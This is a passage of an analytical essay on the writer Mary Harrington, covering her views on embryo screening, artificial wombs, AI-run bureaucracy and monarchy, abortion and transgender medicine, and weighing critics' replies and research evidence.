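Harrington returned to biotechnology in UnHerd (July 2025), after the Washington Post reported on companies that screen embryos for wealthy parents. She called the new genetics the "maturation" of a transhumanism that began with the pill. She accepts that the secular case for helping parents avoid passing on rare disorders is compelling. She objects to going beyond normal health because, she argues, nobody understands well enough how genes interact, and mistakes will harm babies who had no choice. She expects the Right to be as reckless here as she thinks the Left has been over gender medicine.

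The article treats embryo screening and gene editing as stages of one procedure. Rosen (2025), in *Silicon Valley's Consumer Eugenics*, describes the polygenic screening of IVF embryos that start-ups such as Orchid already sell, which adds up the small effects of many genes to estimate a child's risks. Screening doesn't change an embryo's genes. Parents who choose a different embryo get a different child, so it is hard to say that a bad choice injured the child they had. Editing does alter an embryo, so Harrington's warning about damaged children applies to it directly. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and later went to prison.

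Parents who pay for embryo screening may be getting very little for their money. Live Science (2026) reported that there is no agreed standard for how accurate the science must be before companies use it to select embryos, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

In the same UnHerd article, Harrington softens her position on cosmetic procedures. She had told The Daily Signal that she objected to invasive procedures as such, but here she sees "arguably little difference in kind" between moderate Botox and hair dye, and says the danger lies in excess. A rule about degree is easier to accept, but it leaves less clear which procedures count as Meat Lego.

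Her case against artificial wombs is older and more original. UnHerd's *Podbabies* (2022) responds to a concept video for an imaginary factory that would grow 30,000 babies a year in pods. Harrington suggests judging such inventions by their effect on the powerless, and nobody has less power than a newborn. Pregnancy changes a woman's brain and prepares her to devote herself to the child, so gestation "doesn't just create a baby, it creates a mother". Babies grown in a factory would have no such mother, and she fears that some would end up as soldiers, slaves or a source of organs.

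Harrington grants that fathers and adoptive parents can be devoted too, which weakens her argument considerably. Couples who paid for an artificial womb would presumably want the baby, as most couples who hire a surrogate do. One reader objected that mass production was an easy target, since the most likely customers are women who already pay others to carry their children. In those cases, an artificial womb would replace the poor woman whose exploitation Harrington condemns. Her fear is more plausible if a state or company orders the babies, but then the law on who may commission a child would matter more than the technology.

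None of this is close to happening. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks. Baron's *The Artificial Womb on Trial* (2025) still described the evidence as proof of principle in foetal animals. In *The chilling future of pregnancy without women*, Sodha doubted a Chinese scientist's widely shared claim to be developing a "pregnancy robot" and noted that mainstream research aims to help very premature babies. Replacing pregnancy from the start is much harder. Asterisk's *Artificial Wombs When* points out that the human placenta invades the womb unusually deeply and the human brain takes unusually long to develop, so experiments on common laboratory animals are a poor guide.

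Life extension has not got far. In a 2009 study, rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened the lives of mice, but no trial has shown that any drug extends the lives of healthy people. Harrington's objections to a cure for ageing have changed little since the 2023 debate.

### AI and the king

Harrington's fullest treatment of AI is political. In *The King and the Swarm* (First Things, summer 2025), she argues that printing created the kind of person democracy needs, because long books trained readers to follow an argument, keep their own counsel and doubt authority. In her view, phones are undoing that training and AI is speeding up the loss. She cites a Financial Times report that reasoning scores have fallen since the 2010s, and a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers that linked heavier reliance on generative AI with less critical thinking. That study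 relied on office workers' reports of their own habits, so it can't show that AI made anyone less able to think.

Harrington argues that as voters lose the habits formed by reading print, power passes to a "swarm" of officials and procedures with nobody visibly in charge. She expects AI agents to replace many of the officials. She predicts that this will lead to big government run by machines, rather than the smaller state libertarians may hope for. The machines would be even less accountable than the bureaucrats and incapable of caring about anyone. Her remedy is a human ruler, possibly a king, with "a human heart capable of friendship".

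This applies her argument about the body to government. She thinks a state without a human head is as unnatural as a self without a body. But a ruler capable of friendship is also capable of cruelty, and her complaint that the permanent bureaucracy "cannot be voted out" applies equally to kings. Her nearest living model is Nayib Bukele of El Salvador, whose government has locked up more than one in a hundred of its people. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar and a Christian, replied in *rescue me, O Leviathan* that the powerful "love and recognize only power" and will never be our friends. He thinks people who long for such a ruler are avoiding responsibility for governing themselves.

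Harrington is concerned throughout with what AI does to people and who uses it to rule. She has also discussed AI and government with Jonathan Pageau on his podcast. "Meat Lego Gnosticism" doesn't discuss an AI that escapes human control and pursues its own aims, and neither do her UnHerd articles on embryos and wombs. This omission matters for her remedy, because a king at the head of a machine bureaucracy can protect people only if the machines obey him.

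The essay is also hard to reconcile with her hope for a better technology. In her book she calls technological determinism "itself a moral choice", one that surrenders our agency in advance. In the essay she says there is "no reversing this transformation" from print to digital. Harrington (2025), in *Feminism and Identity in the Transhuman Age*, likewise describes the first wave of feminism as an effect of technological change, though one that worked through women's bodies and existing customs. She could consistently say that people can't choose whether a technology arrives but can choose how to live with it, though this leaves less room for reordering the technology itself.

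### A merger in the past

Harrington's next book, also called *The King and the Swarm*, is due from Swift Press on 3 June 2027. According to the publisher, she argues that the Singularity, the moment when humans merge with their machines, has already happened. She attributes it to a worldwide mesh of digital sensors, including the phone in your pocket, and says it has changed politics, sex, family and even consciousness.

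Harrington made the same argument about the pill and the metaverse. When other people predict a strange future, she replies that it arrived some time ago and they missed it because they were looking for something more dramatic. This is often a useful correction, but it also changes what the prediction was about. Kurzweil's Singularity, which he dated to 2045, involves machine intelligence far beyond our own, and people's inability to put down their phones doesn't show whether he was right.

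If merging with technology only means depending on a device that alters how we think, people probably did so in antiquity, through writing, long before the phone. Harrington's own essay quotes the scholar Walter Ong, who held that writing transformed human consciousness more than any other invention. Her claim about the pill has the same problem, because there were older contraceptives.

Both claims are also hard to test as they stand. Harrington counts women on the pill as transhumanists in practice, whatever they believe. She could similarly count someone who leaves their phone at home as resisting the merger, and someone who can't as confirming it. A fairer test would be whether the changes reverse. If schools took phones away and pupils who had grown up with them could soon read long books again, "merger" would seem an exaggerated term for a habit. If their concentration still hadn't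 returned years later, Harrington would have much better evidence that the phone had become part of them.

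## How the phrase was received, and the dispute over transgender medicine

Reviewers who took up "Meat Lego Gnosticism", one of several new terms in *Feminism Against Progress*, mostly used it to criticize gender surgery. N. S. Lyons, who writes the newsletter The Upheaval, applied it to operations that Lyons called a "bloody Frankenstein horror". Nathanael Blake, in Catholic World Report, used it to explain why surgeons remove the breasts of unhappy adolescent girls. *Mary Harrington Takes on the Machine*, a review in Fairer Disputations, said the phrase "deserves to become part of the standard vocabulary" on transgenderism.

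Other writers have used the phrase more loosely. Ashley Hales, in Christianity Today's *The Myth of Tech Utopianism* (2025), lists it with Mammon and with Simon, the magician in Acts who tried to buy the power of the Holy Spirit, as names for the old temptation to become like God. Much of her concern is with AI, including young people who turn to chatbots for therapy or company. Talking to a chatbot doesn't involve treating the body as a set of parts, though it may well isolate the user. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, used "meat lego" without "Gnosticism" to introduce a podcast about political debates ranging from gender to productivity. Josh Herring, in Religion & Liberty Online's *Feminists Against the Sexual Revolution*, explained "Meat Lego" as "interchangeable parts without souls", which is nearly the reverse of Gnosticism, in which the soul is the part worth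 saving.

Many of Harrington's admirers never use the phrase. Roy (2023), in *Hunting for Harmony*, praised the book in the Claremont Review of Books as an ode to the love between mother and child without using it. Avi Woolf doesn't use it either in *Assessing Mary Harrington’s ‘reactionary feminism’*, published in the Washington Examiner. British politicians have also shown more interest in Harrington than in her vocabulary. Jones and Klemperer (2023), in *Liberalism’s own monster*, a hostile review from the left, note that Michael Gove praised her "penetrating insights", that she sat on the board of a think tank headed by two Conservative MPs, Danny Kruger and Miriam Cates, and that a New York venue cancelled one of her events during her 2023 American tour.

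### What sympathetic readers found missing

Fairer Disputations, which lists Harrington among its featured authors, ran a symposium on the book with essays by Elayne Allen, Meghan Murphy, Elise Bohan and Rachel Lu. The journal has also published some of her sharper critics. The usual complaint from her religious readers was that she appeals to human nature without saying what gives it authority. *Mary Harrington Takes on the Machine* expresses doubt that her vision could survive without God, since Christians ground the authority of nature in creation, which she leaves out. Blake thought her advice on sex looked more like "a visceral reaction" than a worked-out view. Alexandra DeSanctis, in a National Review article that EPPC reposted, more kindly called the incompleteness "less a deficiency than an invitation".

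Harrington has since gone some way towards accepting the invitation. In National Catholic Register's *Mary Harrington on Feminism, Motherhood, and the Myths of Progress*, she said that arguments about human nature she had struggled to express "become quite straightforward once you have Scholastic metaphysics to hand". Thomas Aquinas, one of the medieval philosophers known as Scholastics, held that the soul is the form of the body. He meant that the soul makes the body's matter a living human being, and is not a separate thing inside it. On his view, a creature's form also determines what counts as doing well for that creature. This would give Harrington both a basis for denying that self and body are separate and a standard for what is normal.

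This reasoning has implications Harrington may not want. Catholic moralists have used it to rule out condoms as well as the pill. Aquinas also thought the soul survives the body's death, so Christians can't take Harrington's description of the body as "something I am" quite literally. When one reader of Blake's review wrote that we are our bodies, another made this point by replying that "we are not just our bodies".

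The religious reviewers haven't shown that she needs God, either. Philippa Foot was an atheist, yet in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she judged human lives by the standards of our species. Believers also disagree about what counts as flourishing. Herring put the problem most usefully when he wrote that Harrington "lacks a reason beyond pain" for calling anything wrong. If he is right, her case against a medical treatment depends on how much suffering it causes, which researchers can try to measure.

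Many readers also preferred her diagnosis to her remedies. She recommends treating marriage as a working partnership instead of a romance, letting men have their own spaces, and refusing the pill. Robert VerBruggen, in Washington Free Beacon's *The Reactionary Feminist vs. the Meat Legos*, found these chapters "far weaker" than the others and asked how much government force she would use. Bohan, who had debated her at UnHerd, wrote in Fairer Disputations' *Going, Gone* that the proposals lacked precision and realism. Lyons thought they might not be radical enough, and doubted that the word "feminism" was worth rescuing. The Federalist's *Mary Harrington’s Feminism Against Progress Opens an Escape Hatch* (2023) also objected to the word, saying it sets women against men. Public Discourse disagreed with most of these criticisms and praised Harrington for offering ideas people could try in their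 own lives.

Harrington describes a sexual marketplace in which each person bargains alone, and this makes her remedies look weak. A young woman who gives up the pill on Harrington's advice remains in that market and now competes with women who still take it. Harrington also tells readers not to encourage their friends to take the pill, which is a start on a shared rule, but a circle of friends is a small part of the market.

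### Abortion

Harrington calls abortion the "metaphysical keystone" of cyborg theocracy, but she doesn't want to begin with bans. In the extract from her book published in Fairer Disputations, she argues that contraception removed the stigma from sex outside marriage, and that abortion is the backstop for when contraception fails. She argues that banning abortion would leave everything else in place, and that an abrupt ban would probably "immiserate women still further". She also distinguishes Britain, where she thought the question fairly settled, from the United States. In Britain she would resist further liberalisation rather than campaign for prohibition. She judges any policy by whether it brings closer a world in which every baby is welcome and no mother loses standing by welcoming one.

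Harrington's position annoyed people on both sides. *Polluted Erotic Ecologies*, a review in First Things, called her position inconsistent, because the social changes she wants probably require getting rid of the technology. Jones and Klemperer complained that she strengthens the case for a ban while disowning the ban.

The First Things objection seems hasty, because Harrington is predicting what happens when the law changes first. Her prediction has since been tested in America, where the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022 and many states banned it. The Guttmacher Institute still counted more than a million abortions in 2023, the most for over a decade, as women travelled or received pills by post. In the states with bans, Alison Gemmill and colleagues (2025) estimated that births rose by under 2 per cent and infant deaths by more than 5 per cent. These results roughly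 match Harrington's prediction. Her description of Britain is now less accurate, since the House of Commons voted in June 2025 to stop prosecuting women who end their own pregnancies at any stage.

### Detransitioners

Harrington thinks detransitioners, people who stop or reverse a gender transition, show better than anyone that Meat Lego Gnosticism is false. She says she doesn't want to use them as objects in somebody else's argument, and then tells some of their stories. A young man called Ash gave up his cross-sex identity once he discovered how much pleasure his body could give him. Chiara's family sent her to live on a horse farm for a year, where physical work "helped her reconnect to her body". Harrington sees her own history in theirs, though she never went as far. She calls them a living reproof to the idea that a disembodied self is "an infallible judge of its own identity".

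A single detransitioner is enough to show that patients can be wrong, but clinics that assess patients before treating them already assume this. Regret alone can't establish Harrington's larger conclusion that nobody can treat bodies as separate from selves "without doing deep violence to both". People also regret marriages, and that doesn't prove that marriage does violence to everyone who enters it. Counting unhappy patients as evidence for her conclusion also means counting contented ones as evidence against it, so it matters how many there are of each.

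Recorded regret is rare among adults who have had surgery. Bustos and colleagues (2021) pooled 27 studies covering 7,928 patients and put it at about 1 per cent. Wiepjes and colleagues (2018) examined one of the largest cohorts, 6,793 people who had attended an Amsterdam clinic since 1972. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who had their testicles or ovaries removed later regretted it. However, the clinic could find regret only in patients who came back, and about a third had stopped attending. Patients who had regrets took more than ten years, on average, to report them, which is longer than many studies last.

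Some of the missing patients may well have detransitioned. Lisa Littman surveyed 100 detransitioners in 2021 and found that only 24 had told their clinicians. She recruited them partly through online detransition groups, so her survey can't show how common detransition is.

More people stop taking hormones than regret surgery. Roberts and colleagues (2022) followed 952 patients in the American military's health system and found that about 30 per cent had stopped collecting prescriptions within four years. Nobody knows why they stopped, and some may have got hormones elsewhere. Van der Loos and colleagues (2022) used Dutch national prescription records and found that 98 per cent of 720 people who had started treatment in adolescence were still taking hormones. Their clinic had assessed them at length before treatment, which may account for some of the difference.

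Reasons for detransitioning vary as well. In Littman's survey, 60 per cent said they had become more comfortable identifying as their original sex, much as Ash did. Turban and colleagues (2021) used a survey of people who still identified as transgender, about 13 per cent of whom had detransitioned at some point. Most of those who had detransitioned blamed outside pressure, such as family or stigma. Each survey reached the people most likely to give the reason it found to be common. The evidence therefore supports Harrington about some detransitioners, but most patients whom researchers have managed to follow don't seem to have had the same outcome as Ash. For the much larger group of teenagers who came to clinics after about 2015, it is too early to say.

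Hales writes that the Cass Review "showed" that doctors should use transgender medicine much less. Hilary Cass, a paediatrician, reported to NHS England in April 2024 on its gender services for children and young people. For her review, a team at the University of York assessed 103 studies of puberty blockers and hormones in adolescents and rated only two of them high quality. Cass concluded that the evidence was too weak to show how well the treatments work. She advised giving blockers only as part of research and using extreme caution with hormones before 18. She did not conclude that the treatments are harmful, and her findings about young people don't settle how doctors should treat adults. An audit for the review identified fewer than ten detransitioners among 3,306 patients who had left the children's service, but most of the patients had left at about 18, too early for a reliable count.

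McNamara and colleagues (2024), a group of doctors and lawyers writing under Yale's auspices, replied that much of children's medicine rests on evidence of similar quality, and that doctors still have to treat their patients. Cheung and colleagues answered later that year that McNamara's group had misdescribed the review and had written their paper with American court cases in mind.

Both sides of this dispute would presumably accept that good long-term studies could settle much of it, but Harrington may not be able to. If altering a healthy body to suit an inner sense of self does violence to the person, it does so even to patients who flourish afterwards, and no study could show otherwise. She can rest her case on that claim or on the suffering of detransitioners. If she relies on their suffering, she has to be willing to concede should the evidence contradict her.

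### Growing up online

Harrington also offers a reason why so many teenagers became uncomfortable with their bodies. VerBruggen reports that she connects this discomfort with social media, and the First Things review quotes her remark that younger generations grew up partly in a digital world "that is incorporeal by definition".

The timing seems to support Harrington's argument. Referrals to England's gender service for children rose from fewer than 250 in 2011–12 to more than 5,000 in 2021–22, as smartphones became universal. Littman (2018) surveyed 256 parents, recruited largely through websites sceptical of youth transition. Many said that their child came out as transgender after a period of heavier internet use or after friends had transitioned. Bauer and colleagues (2022) found that, among 173 young patients at Canadian clinics, those who had recently recognised their gender were no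 more likely than the others to have supportive friends online.

The trend then reversed, at least in American universities. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann reported in 2025 that the share of students identifying as neither male nor female had fallen from 6.8 per cent in 2023 to 3.6 per cent. The psychologist Jean Twenge found a similar drop among young adults in a separate national survey. Yet in 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 46 per cent of American teenagers were online almost constantly, about twice the share of a decade earlier. Kaufmann concluded that changes in social media use did not explain the decline, which looked to him more like the end of a fashion.

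These surveys have limits. Identifying as non-binary is not the same as wanting surgery, and some students may have become warier of telling a pollster how they identify. If the decline is real, though, it is harder for Harrington to explain than for people who believe in social contagion, because one fashion spread by phone can give way to another. Harrington argues that living online separates people from their bodies, which implies that the numbers should stay high for as long as young people live online.

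### Coming to live in the body

Some transgender writers describe transition as the opposite of what Harrington sees in it. Jay Prosser argued in *Second Skins* (1998) that academic theorists had given too much weight to gender as performance and too little to the body. In the autobiographies he studied, people who had felt estranged from their bodies changed them to feel at home in them. Julia Serano wrote in *Whipping Girl* (2007) that her brain seemed to expect her body to be female, and that she felt the mismatch physically. Like Ash, these writers wanted to stop feeling cut off from the body, but they achieved this through transition rather than by giving it up.

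Harrington could answer that hormones and surgery can't reconcile anyone to a body, because the resulting body is partly a medical product. But she accepts medicine that repairs, and Serano can say that transition repaired something. Harrington would presumably reply that nothing was wrong with the organs. That reply is harder for her to defend than for most people, because she denies that the self is separate from the body. If Serano is her body, then her lasting distress about it is also a condition of her body, and what relieves it is a medical question. Blaming only Serano's mind would bring back the separation Harrington rejects.

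Other transgender writers don't appeal to a true inner self. In a 1994 essay addressed to Victor Frankenstein, Susan Stryker accepted that surgeons had made her body, claimed kinship with the monster, and told her readers that their own bodies were less natural than they supposed. Lyons and Hales also invoke Frankenstein, apparently unaware that Stryker had done so before them. Andrea Long Chu argued in New York magazine in 2024 that people should be free to change sex whatever their gender identity. In Harrington's terms, that makes Chu a bio-libertarian but not a Gnostic.

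### Feminists and liberals

Not all of Harrington's feminist critics defend transition. The gender-critical philosopher Kate Phelan agrees with much of the book, including its claim that feminism has pursued freedom by disowning women's bodies. In *Why ‘Reactionary Feminism’ Is Destined to Fail*, published in Fairer Disputations, she objects that Harrington mistakes a political arrangement for a natural one. Harrington says the pill took away women's reason for refusing sex. Phelan asks why a woman should need any reason beyond "No". Her answer draws on Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* (1988), which argues that the men who founded the liberal state agreed to be governed in return for a right of access to women. If that right still exists, getting rid of the pill only gives women a better excuse for refusing. It may also make wives safer by leaving prostitutes to meet the demands that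 wives can refuse.

Pateman's contract is a story about political theory, and Phelan's evidence that it still governs sex is fairly thin. Phelan's question about refusal is a good one even without the contract. Harrington could say that she is describing how women's bargaining position changed, and that a rule everyone accepts protects a shy nineteen-year-old better than her own "No" does. But then the protection comes from the rule, and people could in principle agree on a rule about respecting refusals that had nothing to do with pregnancy.

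Sophie Lewis, whom Harrington uses as an example of cyborg feminism, attacks right-wing feminism in general in Political Research Associates' *Feminists Against Women* (2025), which doesn't discuss Harrington by name. Lewis argues that right-wing feminists really are feminists and that the left should fight them as such. She dates anti-trans feminism to about 1973 and describes it as a reaction against a women's movement that had generally welcomed trans women. Her argument implies that Harrington is a feminist, a label The Federalist wants Harrington to drop. The media scholar Jilly Boyce Kay accuses reactionary feminism of "bio-essentialism" and of copying the fatalism of the manosphere, the online world of resentful men. Her examples include dating influencers who teach women to be ruthless, and the charge fits them better than it fits Harrington, who urges men and women to settle down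 together. Jones and Klemperer think an alliance between Harrington and radical feminists founded on opposing transgender rights may not last, because radical feminists want to abolish the social roles attached to sex and Harrington wants to keep some of them.

Mounk made the liberal objection, that technology doesn't dictate a society's laws, in *Mary Harrington on Feminism*, a podcast conversation. He pointed out that countries with the same contraceptive pill have adopted very different laws on prostitution and pornography, so the permissive laws are a choice. Harrington answered that her book is only about the English-speaking world. Mounk also suspected that her real target was a set of urban professionals who look down on mothers at home, and said that a proper liberalism would respect those mothers' decisions. Harrington agreed about the target, but said that this set "has the microphone",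 because women with small children can't get to the meetings. She credits the smartphone with finally letting them join in.

That answer won't work for gender medicine. About half the American states ban puberty blockers and hormones as treatments for gender dysphoria in minors, while others protect access by law. In December 2024, Britain indefinitely extended its ban on new prescriptions of blockers for under-18s. People in all of these places speak English, and their doctors have the same drugs.
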